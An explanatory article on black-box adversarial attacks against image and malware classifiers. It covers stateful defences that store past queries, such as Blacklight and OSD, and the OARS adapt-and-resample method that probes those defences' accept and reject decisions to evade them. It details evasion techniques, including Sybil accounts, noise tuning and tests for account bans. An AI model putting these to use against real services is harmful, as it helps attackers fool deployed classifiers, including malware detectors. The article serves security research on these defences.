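# Adapt-and-resample attacks that learn from a defence's accept and reject decisions

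## Black-box attacks and the defences that remember past queries

An adapt-and-resample attack is a method of fooling a machine-learning service that rejects suspicious queries. The attacker records which queries the service accepts and rejects, and uses that record to choose the next ones. Researchers developed these attacks against defences that store past queries and block new ones that are too similar to them. Those defences were a response to an older family of attacks.

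Companies such as Google, Amazon and Clarifai sell access to image classifiers over the internet. A customer uploads a picture and gets back a class, such as "cat" or "truck", while the model's internal numbers (its weights) stay on the company's servers. This is black-box access; somebody who holds the weights has white-box access. Either way the classifier is open to adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, state the condition exactly. Let $x_{vic}$ be the original input, $y$ its true class and $f(x)$ the class that the model assigns to an input $x$. Then $x_{adv}$ is an adversarial example when

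$$f(x_{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x_{adv} - x_{vic}\| \leq \epsilon .$$

$\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change to the original that still counts as a valid attack. The budget is hard to interpret without its norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance across all the values, usually rescaled so that large and small pictures are comparable. Most of the image-classifier experiments below use a budget of 0.05 with colour values from 0 to 1, so under $\ell_\infty$ no value changes by more than about 13 of the 255 steps in a normal image file. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) chose 0.05 in *Blacklight* because many black-box attacks failed at 0.03, a standard white-box budget, even with no defence in place.

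Attacks also depend on how much information the service returns. A soft-label service returns a probability for every class, while a hard-label service returns only the predicted class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because it needs a particular wrong class.

### Searching with nothing but answers

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient of its loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct class, and the gradient shows which way to change each colour value to raise the loss fastest. A query-based attack lacks this gradient, so it builds the adversarial example by sending many inputs and using only the outputs. Feng and colleagues break such attacks down into three operations, and most attacks use at least two of them.

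The first is estimating a gradient. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed how to do this economically in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), with a technique named Natural Evolution Strategies, or NES. The attacker adds random noise to the current picture $x$ in $n$ different directions $u_1, \ldots, u_n$, queries each noisy copy, and averages the directions, weighting each by the loss it produced:

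$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x + \sigma u_i)\, u_i$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives the usual refinement, which is to draw half of the directions at random and use their opposites as the other half.

A made-up picture with two pixels is enough to see it work. Suppose both pixels stand at 0.50, the loss there is 1.00, and the true gradient, which the attacker cannot see, is (2, −1). With $\sigma = 0.1$ and two random directions plus their opposites, the attacker sends four queries:

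| Direction $u$ | Query sent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.60, 0.55) | 1.15 |
| (−1, −0.5) | (0.40, 0.45) | 0.85 |
| (−0.5, 1) | (0.45, 0.60) | 0.80 |
| (0.5, −1) | (0.55, 0.40) | 1.20 |

Multiplying each direction by its loss and adding the results gives (0.50, −0.25). Dividing by $\sigma n = 0.4$ gives an estimate of (1.25, −0.625). This is shorter than the true gradient but points in exactly the same direction, because the two directions happen to be at right angles. Including the opposite of each direction improves the estimate. With only the first and third queries, the formula gives (3.75, 6.875), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel because the background loss of 1.00 no longer cancels out. A real picture has thousands of values and needs far more queries, all clustered around one point as they are here.

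NES then moves every value by a fixed amount $\lambda$ in the direction of the estimate's sign and trims the result to fit the budget. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the two pixels go to 0.51 and 0.49. Attacks generally shrink their steps as they approach a solution, so successive pictures become more alike.

Hard-label attacks typically add a third operation, which locates the decision boundary. This boundary is the surface in the space of possible pictures where the predicted class changes. The attacks start from a picture that the model already misclassifies, often a genuine picture of another class, and work back towards the original. To find the boundary, the attacker queries the halfway point between the two pictures, keeps the half that contains the change of class, and repeats. After ten halvings, neighbouring queries are about a thousandth of the starting distance apart.

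Six attacks recur in tests of stateful defences. Two need soft labels:

- NES uses gradient estimation and steps, as above.
- Square skips the gradient. It paints randomly placed squares onto the picture at the full budget, keeps those that raise the loss, and moves on to smaller squares.

The other four work with hard labels:

- Boundary takes random sideways steps along the decision boundary and small steps inward towards the original.
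- HSJA (HopSkipJumpAttack) finds the boundary by halving, estimates a gradient there from yes-or-no answers, and then tries a large step, halving it until the result is still misclassified.
- QEBA is HSJA with the noise drawn from a smaller set of directions, which saves queries.
- SurFree estimates no gradient. It tries random directions at right angles to the line back to the original, looking for one in which the boundary lies nearer.

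The number of queries these attacks need varies widely. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Li and colleagues counted an average of about 12,600 queries for soft-label NES against an undefended classifier and 67,100 for its hard-label variant. Boundary took about 6,100, and HSJA, QEBA and SurFree took between 1,000 and 1,400 each. Hard-label NES needs so many because it has to reconstruct probabilities by counting labels. By default, it queries 50 neighbours of each of four noisy copies of the image, so each gradient estimate takes 200 queries.

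### One query's path through a stateful defence

A stateful defence looks for near-copies like those 200, which ordinary customers rarely send. Li and colleagues studied an attack on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that consecutive queries in the attack were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly paired ordinary pictures. A defence that keeps a history of queries can therefore catch an attack in progress without having to decide whether any single picture is malicious, which detectors have done poorly.

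Besides the classifier, such a defence has four parts, which can be illustrated with Blacklight, a system built by Li and colleagues. The *feature extractor* reduces a picture to something compact. A CIFAR-10 picture, for example, is a row of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. Blacklight's extractor first adds a secret random offset to each value and sorts the results into bins 50 units wide, so that most tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window of 20 values along the row, one place at a time, which yields 3,053 overlapping segments. A one-way hash function turns each segment into a random-looking code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The top 50 codes in numerical order become the picture's fingerprint.

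The *query store* holds the fingerprints of earlier queries, and Blacklight adds the new one to it. The *similarity procedure* finds the stored fingerprint that shares the most codes with the new one. The *action function* then applies the similarity threshold. If more than 25 of the 50 codes match, Blacklight treats the query as too similar to a stored one, which is called a collision, and rejects it. Otherwise the unaltered picture goes to the classifier and the customer gets an answer. Feng and colleagues express the same rule as a distance of 0.5 between fingerprints, and on their scale a higher threshold is stricter.

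A rough calculation, assuming that values fall evenly within the bins, shows why this catches ordinary attacks. NES's default noise of 0.001 moves a colour value by about a quarter of a unit. This pushes roughly one value in 200 across a bin edge and leaves about nine windows in ten unchanged, so the fingerprints match almost completely. If every value moves by five units, one in ten crosses an edge, and only about an eighth of the windows stay unchanged. The defence therefore depends on attackers sending small changes, and an attack that worked with larger ones would get past it.

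The other early defences fill the same four slots differently. The first of them came from Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*; it now goes by OSD, for original stateful detection. Its extractor is a small neural network, a similarity encoder, that turns a picture into 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of pictures to minimise

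$$\|e_i - e_p\|^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|^2\right)$$

where $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of a picture and a slightly altered copy of it, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ those of two unrelated pictures. The first term pulls copies together. The second pushes unrelated pictures apart until they are at least a margin $m$ away from each other. A rotated dog therefore stays near the original dog, which is not true of raw pixel distance. OSD then takes the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours among that account's past queries, and bans the account if the average is too small.

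PIHA (Perceptual Image HAshing), by Seok-Hwan Choi, Jinmyeong Shin and Yoon-Ho Choi, is closer to Blacklight but uses a hash designed for images. It blurs the picture, converts it to another colour system, and encodes the texture of each small block. Pusan National University describes the hash as stable under small perturbations and colour changes.

The fourth defence, described in *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* (Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues, 2022), is meant to protect malware detectors from attackers who disguise malicious programs aimed at industrial devices. Feng and colleagues call it IIoT-SDA. It arranges a program's bytes as a grid and passes the grid through a similarity encoder, much as OSD encodes a photograph.

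| Defence | What it compares | Query store | Collision test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSD | Neural encodings of pictures | Per account | Average distance to 50 nearest neighbours | Bans the account |
| Blacklight | Hashes of binned pixel segments | Global | Overlap with the single closest fingerprint | Rejects the query |
| PIHA | Perceptual hashes of image blocks | Global | Distance to the single closest hash | Rejects the query |
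| IIoT-SDA | Neural encodings of program bytes | Per account | Distance to 11 nearest neighbours | Rejects the query |

None of the four defences can stop an attacker who trains a substitute model locally, builds the adversarial example on it, and sends only that example, because there is no series of similar queries to detect. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation and propose pairing their detector with a classifier trained to resist such transferred examples.

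### Why fake accounts led to a global store

OSD's own results show that it answers most of an attack's queries even when it works perfectly. Chen and colleagues ran the hard-label version of NES against it and recorded 6,377 detections over an average of 325,200 queries. Boundary set off 288 detections over 14,720 queries. Both work out at one detection every 51 queries, which is the fastest rate possible for a test that needs 50 stored neighbours, and the other 50 queries still got an answer.

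Chen and colleagues had reasoned that this would be enough if each new account required something like a valid credit card or phone number, because an attacker would need hundreds of accounts to get one picture misclassified. Li and colleagues thought the assumption unsafe, since attackers routinely run fake ("Sybil") accounts in bulk. In one of their examples, the attacker opened a new account after every ban. OSD caught 6 of the 328 queries, the classifier answered the other 322, and the attack succeeded. A more careful attacker could find the limit, send perhaps 30 queries from each account, and never trigger a ban. Faster attacks have further weakened Chen and colleagues' argument. Feng and colleagues needed an average of only three accounts to complete SurFree against OSD.

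If a defence keeps everybody's queries in one store, an attacker gains nothing by changing accounts. This is too slow with OSD's design. Li and colleagues measured 12 seconds to check one query against a million stored ones, while the classifier itself needs about 50 milliseconds. Hashes avoid this delay because a computer can look one up directly instead of searching the whole list. Blacklight's check took 4 to 8 milliseconds on the same task, however many fingerprints the store held, and a million fingerprints fit in about 2 gigabytes.

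A global store also changes the sensible response to a collision from banning the account to rejecting the query. Bans do little against an attacker with many accounts, and they punish an innocent customer severely for one picture that happens to collide. Rejecting the query harms that customer much less, but it lets the attacker continue, so the defence must catch nearly every attack query instead of one in 51. IIoT-SDA combines rejection with per-account histories, so it shares OSD's problem that a new account starts with an empty history.

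The store of past queries can't grow forever, and Li and colleagues assume that the operator empties it every day or so. A patient attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next reset. Li and colleagues estimate that HSJA, the fastest attack they tried this way, would need 1,092 resets, or about three years at one reset a day.

### What the experiments measure

The attack success rate, one of three measures that recur in tests of these defences, is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker finds a valid adversarial example within the query limit, commonly 100,000 queries. It needs to be compared with the rate when no defence is running. Hard-label NES succeeded on only 20% of ImageNet pictures in Li and colleagues' tests without a defence, so a low rate against a defended model may have little to do with the defence. The rate also depends on what the attacker does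 after a rejection. Li and colleagues let their attacks continue, whereas the standard attacks that Feng and colleagues use for comparison stop at the first collision.

The false positive rate is the share of ordinary users' queries that the defence wrongly treats as part of an attack. It depends heavily on who the users are. Blacklight's rate was below 0.1% on the test pictures that Li and colleagues used to set its threshold, but 1.74% on still frames from videos, where neighbouring frames are near-copies. A service that receives video should expect a rate of around 1.74%.

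Queries to detection is the number of queries an attack makes before the defence first flags it. For Blacklight on CIFAR-10, the average ranges from 2 for NES to 25 for Boundary, compared with more than 50 for OSD. A low number is reassuring when detection ends the attack. When the defence only rejects queries, the attacker can keep going, so the number is a poor guide to whether the attack will eventually succeed. Li and colleagues therefore also report detection coverage, the share of an attack's queries that the defence flags. Blacklight's coverage on CIFAR-10 was over 96% for every attack except Boundary, where it was 64%, compared with roughly 2% for OSD.

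### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues, who had built a stateful defence, also made the first attempt to get around one, using a method they call query blinding. Before sending a picture, the attacker alters it at random, hoping that the altered copies no longer resemble one another while the classifier's answer stays the same. The attack then treats the answer as the one for the unaltered picture. Later tests usually use a random rotation of up to 10 degrees, a shift of up to 10% and a zoom of up to 10%.

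Altering the queries to hide them from Blacklight mostly fails, and Li and colleagues' experiments show why fairly clearly, because they first ran the blinded attacks on a classifier with no defence. With all three alterations combined, HSJA succeeded on 15% of pictures, down from close to 100%, and ECO, a soft-label attack that searches block by block, fell to zero. NES still succeeded on 60% and Boundary on 90%, but Blacklight detected every attack that had succeeded. Random noise gave the same result more gradually. At a standard deviation of 0.005, some attacks still worked and Blacklight caught them all, while at 0.05 no attack worked even without Blacklight. The noise ruined the search well before it was strong enough to hide the queries.

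Random changes to the queries disrupt these searches because the searches need precision. A gradient estimate depends on small differences in loss between neighbouring pictures, and a random rotation can easily change the loss by more than that. The Boundary attack sets its step size from how often recent steps stayed on the misclassified side. When Chen and colleagues changed the brightness of each query at random, the attack got a wrong estimate of the boundary's shape, cut its steps too far and stalled, and its success rate dropped from 100% to 2%.

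Some alterations reduce an attack's success rate less than others. In the same experiments, NES succeeded 55% of the time with random brightness changes, 7% with rotations, and 76% with a neural network trained to produce altered copies that keep their class. OSD still flagged the neural-network version an average of 97 times per success. Against the newer defences, where a single collision ended the run, Feng and colleagues found success rates below 5% for every blinded attack except Square, which sometimes finishes within two or three queries, before the defence has stored many queries to compare against.

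One problem with blinding is that it uses no feedback. The attacker fixes the range of rotations or the amount of noise in advance, without knowing how much is needed to evade the particular defence, and gains nothing from a rejected query. Feng and colleagues' method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), uses the rejections to find how much is needed.

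## How the attack learns from accepted and rejected queries

An attacker who queries a service with a stateful defence doesn't know which feature extractor the operator chose, what the similarity threshold is, or whether the service has such a defence at all. The service returns the classifier's answer if the new picture is different enough from everything in the query store, and rejects the query if the picture is too similar to something there. Each response therefore gives the attacker one bit of information about the hidden similarity rule, and OARS, built by Feng and colleagues, uses this information. The "oracle" in its name is a computer-science term for a black box that answers a fixed kind of question without showing how it reached the answer. Here the oracle is the stateful defence, and the attacker uses it to find out whether a picture is too close to an earlier one.

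The attacker can interpret these bits because the nearest entries in the store are usually the attacker's own. Suppose the attacker sends a picture $x$, then a copy of $x$ with a little random noise. If the service rejects the copy, the noise was too small. If it then answers a copy with more noise, the threshold lies between the two amounts, and a few more queries narrow the gap. This measures the threshold in the attack's own units, such as the size of the noise, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether the service compares hashes or neural encodings. For this reason, Feng and colleagues could use the same settings against different defences on the same dataset. They left each defence running throughout, so the measuring queries faced the same checks as the rest of the attack.

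Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, attribute the weakness to defences judging each query by its similarity to the closest stored one. This sets a fixed threshold between accepted and rejected queries, which an attacker can locate by probing on both sides of it. The attacker must also be able to tell a rejection from an ordinary answer, which is easy when the service openly refuses to classify the picture.

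### Choosing where to draw queries from

Rejection sampling is a statistical technique for drawing from a distribution that one can test for but can't write down. The statistician draws from a simpler distribution, called the proposal distribution, and keeps the draws that pass the test. In OARS, the attacker wants the queries most similar to the current picture $x$ among those that cause no collision, and the defence performs the test. The proposal distribution is whatever random choice the original attack already makes, such as adding noise to $x$, with one adjustable parameter $\theta$, such as the size of the noise.

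The setting of $\theta$ largely decides whether the method is affordable. Write $c(\theta)$ for the collision rate, the probability that the defence rejects a query drawn with that setting. If $\theta$ is too small, nearly every query collides and the attacker uses up the query limit on rejections. If it is too large, the service answers every query but the answers concern pictures so far from $x$ that they are of little help. The attacker wants the smallest value at which the collision rate is no higher than some tolerated rate $r$:

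$$\theta_{opt} = \min\{\theta : c(\theta) \leq r\}$$

Feng and colleagues find this value by binary search, which works only if collisions become rarer as $\theta$ grows. They assume that this is so. The same six researchers gave the assumption some theoretical backing in a companion paper. There, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, start with a toy defence that rounds every colour value to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if all the rounded values match those of an earlier one. Take a single value that sits in the middle of its rounding bin, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\beta$, measured in bin widths. The probability that the value stays in its bin, so that the defence flags the query, is

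$$2\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability is about 95% when $\beta$ is 0.25, 68% when it is 0.5, and 38% when it is 1. It keeps falling as the noise grows, as the binary search requires.

Hooda and colleagues then tested the real feature extractors of Blacklight and PIHA on two large image collections. They added noise of four different sizes to 100 pictures and varied the similarity threshold. At every threshold, the operator had to accept more false positives to detect larger noise at the same rate. This supports the assumption well when the adjustable parameter is the size of random noise. OARS also tunes step sizes, stopping distances and the number of painted squares, and for those the assumption is supported only by its plausibility and the attacks' success.

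### The adapt stage

Feng and colleagues call the search for $\theta_{opt}$ the adapt stage. For the gradient estimate in NES, the parameter is the noise size $\sigma$. The attacker picks a lower limit $\sigma_{lo}$ and an upper limit $\sigma_{hi}$ and then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the midpoint of the two limits.
2. Send a batch of copies of $x$ with noise of that size, and count how many the service rejects.
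3. If the rejected share is above the tolerated rate, the noise is too small, so move the lower limit up to the midpoint. Otherwise move the upper limit down to the midpoint.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps and use the final upper limit as the noise size.

It makes sense to return the upper limit, because it is the smallest noise size that has passed a test. But if every midpoint fails, the procedure returns the original upper limit, which the attacker has never tried.

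For NES on CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues searched between 0.05 and 0.5 (with colour values running from 0 to 1), took 10 steps with 20 queries each, and tolerated no collisions. Here is how the first half of such a search might go against an imaginary defence, with invented rejection counts.

| Step | Limits before | Noise tested | Rejected, out of 20 | Limits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 to 0.5000 | 0.2750 | 0 | 0.0500 to 0.2750 |
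| 2 | 0.0500 to 0.2750 | 0.1625 | 0 | 0.0500 to 0.1625 |
| 3 | 0.0500 to 0.1625 | 0.1063 | 14 | 0.1063 to 0.1625 |
| 4 | 0.1063 to 0.1625 | 0.1344 | 1 | 0.1344 to 0.1625 |
| 5 | 0.1344 to 0.1625 | 0.1484 | 0 | 0.1344 to 0.1484 |

One rejection in step 4 raises the lower limit, since the tolerated rate is zero. Each step halves the interval, so ten steps shrink the original width of 0.45 by a factor of 1,024, to about 0.0004. The whole search takes 200 queries. Successful attacks using the OARS version of NES against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 took about 1,540 queries on average, so an attack of that length could include only a few searches of this size.

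The noise in this example is much larger than the NES default of 0.001. Even its lower limit is fifty times that, and many colour values in the noisy copies change by more than the perturbation budget of 0.05. The attack is still valid because the budget applies only to the final adversarial example, not to the queries used to find it.

Twenty queries are too small a sample to justify the precision implied by the interval of 0.0004. If the true collision rate at some noise size is 5%, the chance of no collisions in 20 queries is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, and the search would then accept that noise size. At a true rate of 10%, it would do so 12% of the time. Errors in the other direction are also common. A noise size with a true rate of only 1% produces at least one collision in 18% of batches, after which the search moves up and can never return to it. The first error leaves the attacker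 with some unexpected rejections, and the second with more noise than necessary. Neither is serious if the attacker can easily replace the rejected queries.

Other settings are less strict. Feng and colleagues tolerated a collision rate of 5% in the search for the noise size, both for HSJA and for NES on ImageNet. This allows one rejection in 20 queries. They tolerated 13% for NES's step size on ImageNet, which allows two.

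The attacker has to choose the limits of the search beforehand. Feng and colleagues started from values that usually work for the ordinary attack on an undefended model, then watched how the attack progressed on one or two images. They say this takes about 1,000 queries and less than 15 minutes, once per dataset. That seems minor, though an attacker facing a live service would have to do it too.

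The choice of search limits can also hide how weak a defence is. Noise of 0.05 moves a colour value by about 10 units on average, and Blacklight's bins are 50 units wide. By the same rough calculation as before, this pushes one value in five across a bin edge and leaves only about 1% of the 20-value windows unchanged. Blacklight should therefore accept almost all such queries. The CIFAR-10 search for NES would then end at its lower limit, without showing how much less noise would have been enough.

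Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, later recorded the noise that OARS settled on for two hard-label attacks against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. The noise was spread evenly between −6.5 and 6.5 colour units for HSJA, and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.0 for Boundary. Both move a value by a little over 3 units on average, which should leave about a quarter of the windows unchanged, comfortably below the half that Blacklight requires. This is roughly a third of the noise at NES's lower limit.

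Lee and colleagues also tried a defence that rounds colour values partly at random, which disturbs the attack's measurements. Two similar pictures can register as different by chance, so noise that is too small sometimes passes the test. The search returned 2% to 11% less noise than with ordinary rounding, which they report was too little to evade detection. The effect is small, and an attacker who suspected it could send larger batches or add a safety margin.

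### The resample stage

Once the noise size is set, the attacker collects answers for the gradient estimate by drawing noise of that size, adding it to $x$ and sending the result. If the service rejects the query, the attacker discards that noise and draws again. This continues until the attacker has enough answers or reaches a limit on retries, which Feng and colleagues set at 5 for NES and 20 for HSJA on CIFAR-10. The attacker then estimates the gradient from the answers collected, even if there is only one. The gradient formula stays the same, except that the average covers only the answered queries.

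The cost of resampling follows directly from the collision rate. If the attacker needs $n$ answers and each query collides with probability $c$, the expected number of queries without a retry limit is

$$\frac{n}{1-c}$$

To get 50 answers at a collision rate of 5%, the attacker sends about 53 queries, so the error in the binary search adds about three queries per estimate. At a rate of 50% the attacker needs 100 queries, and at 99% it needs 5,000. Resampling on its own therefore does little for an attack like NES at its default noise of 0.001, where the noisy copies are almost identical by Blacklight's measure and another draw produces another collision. The attacker needs the adapt stage to reach a region where most draws pass, and the resample stage to replace the draws that are rejected.

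Discarded queries can also cause later ones to be rejected. The defence usually stores each query before deciding whether to reject it, so every probe becomes one more picture that later queries must differ from. This is less of an obstacle when the queries are copies of $x$ with random noise added. In a picture with thousands of colour values, two independent noise patterns are almost at right angles to each other, so two noisy copies lie about 1.4 times as far from each other as either does from $x$. A copy that is far enough from $x$ will usually be far enough from the other copies too.

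### Taking a step and finding the boundary

After estimating the gradient, NES moves to a new picture and repeats the process. The new picture is also a query, and if the step is small, the defence may reject it as too similar to the previous picture. This becomes more likely as the attack goes on and its steps get shorter. OARS looks for the smallest step that the defence accepts.

The adapt stage works as before, with the step size $\lambda$ in place of the noise. To measure the collision rate for a given $\lambda$, the attacker moves each colour value up or down by $\lambda$, independently and with equal probability, and checks how many of these trial steps the service rejects. The attacker then takes a real step of the chosen size in the direction of the estimated gradient. If the service rejects it, the attacker resamples by trying another gradient direction.

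In the CIFAR-10 settings for NES, the lower and upper limits for the step are both 0.1, so there is no search to run. This step is twice the perturbation budget, and NES trims every new picture to fit the budget. After trimming, each value is therefore 0.05 above or below the original, unless it reaches pure black or white first. Two successive pictures then differ only in the values where the estimated direction has changed, and those differ by 0.1, or about 25 colour units. A step collides when too few directions have changed. A fresh estimate from new random noise will change some of them, which is presumably why trying again helps. Feng and colleagues allowed up to 20 tries.

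Most hard-label attacks find the decision boundary by binary search, so successive queries get closer together until the defence rejects one. In OARS, the attacker stops the search before that happens.

Suppose the two pictures are one unit apart and the defence rejects anything closer than 0.1 to an earlier query. The first query is at the halfway point. The second lies 0.25 from its nearest neighbours on the line, the third 0.125, and the fourth 0.0625, so the defence rejects the fourth. Formally, the attacker draws a stopping distance at random, with every value from zero up to a limit $a$ equally likely, and tunes $a$ by binary search, starting from the full distance between the pictures. After a rejection, the attacker would draw a new stopping distance and search the line again. Feng and colleagues' implementation instead falls back on the query before the rejected one, which has the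 same effect as doubling the stopping distance and needs no further queries.

The drawback is that the attacker locates the boundary less precisely. In the example, the attacker knows its position only to within about an eighth of a unit, while an undefended service would allow a thousandth or better. This can spoil the next gradient estimate in attacks such as HSJA, because if the starting picture is too far from the boundary, all the noisy copies get the same label and the attacker learns nothing about the gradient's direction.

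### What changes in the other attacks

The other five attacks use the same two stages, applied to whichever operations they have. The table lists what the attacker tunes in each.

| Attack | Gradient estimate | Step | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Size of the random noise | Change per colour value | None |
| Square | None | Number of squares painted at once | None |
| HSJA and QEBA | Distance of the noisy copies from the current picture | Length of the step | Earlier stop |
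| SurFree | None | Smallest change of angle | Earlier stop |
| Boundary | None | Size of the sideways step | Size of the inward step |

Square needs a different kind of parameter because it keeps the picture close to the edge of the perturbation budget at every iteration (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019, *Square Attack*), so the attacker can't make queries less alike by painting the squares more strongly. The OARS version instead paints several squares at once and searches for the smallest number that avoids a collision. It repeats the search whenever the attack moves on to smaller squares, because a small square changes less of the picture. The settings are unusually lenient, with up to 300 retries and, in one of the two searches that Feng and colleagues list for Square, a tolerated collision rate of 50%. Square can lose half its queries because it only checks whether the latest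 change raised the loss, provided that it succeeds within a few hundred queries.

HSJA draws its noisy copies from the surface of a sphere around the current picture, so the attacker tunes the sphere's radius. Feng and colleagues searched radii between 1 and 2 on CIFAR-10 and between 1.5 and 5 on ImageNet. The OARS version also tunes the length of HSJA's step so that repeatedly halving it doesn't produce a collision. QEBA needs no further changes.

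SurFree mixes the direction back to the original with a random perpendicular direction, in proportions set by an angle. A larger angle gives a more distinct query, so the attacker searches for the smallest change of angle that the service accepts. If a query collides, SurFree can try another of the many random directions, up to a limit of 100 tries on the image datasets.

The Boundary attack adjusts its two step sizes using feedback from the classifier, which can easily shrink the steps until every query collides with an earlier one. OARS also uses the defence's accept and reject decisions to set a minimum for both step sizes.

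The method can be used on text as well as images. To attack a text classifier, Feng and colleagues used the number of edits as the adjustable parameter, inserting or removing spaces and words until a query was a given number of edits away from the original. They describe this as preliminary, but it shows that an attack using the method needs a single quantity that makes queries less alike as it increases.

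### Finding out whether accounts matter

The adapt stage deliberately causes collisions. In the worked search above, the attacker caused 15 in the first 100 queries. Collisions do the attacker little harm if the defence only rejects queries, but if it bans the account after a collision, as OSD does, the attacker may lose an account each time and may do better with an ordinary attack spread over several accounts. The choice depends on whether the service bans accounts and whether accounts share a store.

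Feng and colleagues propose a test with two accounts:

1. From account A, the attacker sends the same picture $x$ repeatedly until the service detects it, or until some limit. If the attacker reaches the limit without a detection, the service probably has no stateful defence.
2. After a detection, the attacker checks whether account A still works. If it doesn't, the service bans accounts.
3. From account B, the attacker sends $x$ once. If the service detects it, the two accounts share a global store. If the service answers, each account probably has its own history.

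Sending an identical picture is the quickest way to cause a collision under any similarity rule. Blacklight should reject the second copy because its fingerprint matches the first exactly, so the whole test would take three queries. OSD can't react until it has stored 50 neighbours, so testing it takes about 50 queries and gets one account banned. If the attacker uses the first picture of the planned attack as $x$ and account B gets an answer, that answer also counts as the attack's first query.

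The test takes little effort, and an operator should assume that a competent attacker will know the answer to both questions. It works only if the defence reacts quickly and visibly. A service that banned accounts a day later would at first appear to have no defence.

### When the attack can succeed

OARS can find a usable query only if some query near the current picture is different enough from the stored ones for the defence to accept it, and close enough to the picture for the classifier's answer to help the search. This means the smallest noise that the defence accepts must be no larger than the largest noise that still gives a useful gradient. If it is larger, the binary search will still return a noise size and the service will still answer the attacker's queries, but the answers won't give the attack a useful direction.

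The two-pixel example used earlier to explain NES hid this problem, because its loss rose and fell along perfectly straight lines, and on a straight slope any amount of noise gives the same estimate. Real losses curve. Take a picture with a single pixel at 0.5 and the loss

$$L(x) = 1 + 0.1\,\sin\big(10\,(x - 0.5)\big)$$

The true gradient at 0.5 is exactly 1. If the attacker queries one point at a distance $\sigma$ above and one at the same distance below, the NES formula gives $0.1\,\sin(10\sigma)/\sigma$:

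| Noise size $\sigma$ | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | −0.19 |

Suppose a defence accepts queries once the noise reaches 0.1. The attacker's gradient estimate is then 16% too small, but it still has the right sign, which is all NES uses. If the defence forced the noise up to 0.4, the sign would be wrong and the attack would move in the wrong direction. Repeating the queries wouldn't help, because the error comes from the positions of the two points and has no random part to average out. In real images, with thousands of values and random query directions, more queries reduce the random part of the error but not the part due to curvature.

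Hooda and colleagues also measured this second half of the condition. They estimated gradients with different amounts of noise, followed each one, and found that the loss rose less when the noise was larger. So an attacker who adds noise to avoid detection makes less progress. They also offer a theorem to this effect, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because it doesn't hold as stated. It implies that the length of the estimate approaches that of the true gradient as the noise shrinks, but the quantity in the theorem shrinks to zero along with the noise.

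The gap between the two limits depends on the defence. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues compared Blacklight with a coarser similarity test that used bins 80 units wide and sampled segments from more of the picture. Against Blacklight, OARS settled on noise of up to 8.1 units for HSJA and a standard deviation of 4.7 for Boundary, and the attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of the pictures, respectively. Against the coarser test, OARS settled on about twice as much noise for each attack, and neither succeeded on any picture within 50,000 queries. This fits the condition well, but the experiment covered only 20 pictures. The CIFAR-10 half of the experiment can't support the same comparison because the attacks failed against Blacklight too. Feng and colleagues had succeeded with both attacks on that dataset, so Lee and colleagues' version of the attack may have been weaker.

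The condition also differs between attacks. Square relies only on whether a change raised the loss, which a heavily altered image can often show, while NES estimates a gradient from small differences between neighbouring images. A similarity rule might leave no useful queries for NES and plenty for Square, so a defence has to leave none for any attack that an adversary could choose. Some designers try to do this with a better feature extractor. *AdvQDet* (2024) takes this approach, and its detector needs fewer than three queries on average to flag an ordinary attack.

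## Measuring how exposed a query-rejecting defence is

Researchers have to attack a defence to find out how exposed it is to OARS, because its design doesn't reveal how much noise an attacker can add before the classifier's answers stop being useful. Feng and colleagues attacked all four of the early defences, running the classifiers and defences themselves, and later researchers have largely reused their set-up. These tests and all the later ones discussed below are laboratory tests. The results apply to a commercial service only so far as it behaves like the laboratory copy.

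Feng and colleagues used CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CelebaHQ and the collection of industrial-device programs for which IIoT-SDA was designed. CelebaHQ consists of celebrity portraits, and the classifier had to identify which of 307 people each one showed. Blacklight and PIHA were tested on all three image datasets, but OSD only on CIFAR-10, because no version of it existed for the others. In each setting, Feng and colleagues attacked 100 inputs, with a limit of 100,000 queries per input and a perturbation budget of 0.05 for images and 0.2 for programs. NES, HSJA and QEBA had to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, while Square, SurFree and Boundary had the easier task of reaching any wrong class.

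They ran every attack in five configurations:

1. The standard attack, which ends at the first collision.
2. The standard attack with query blinding, which also ends at the first collision.
3. The standard attack with resampling. The noise and step sizes stay at their defaults, but the attacker replaces each rejected query and carries on.
4. Query blinding with resampling.
5. Full OARS, which adapts the noise and step sizes and also resamples.

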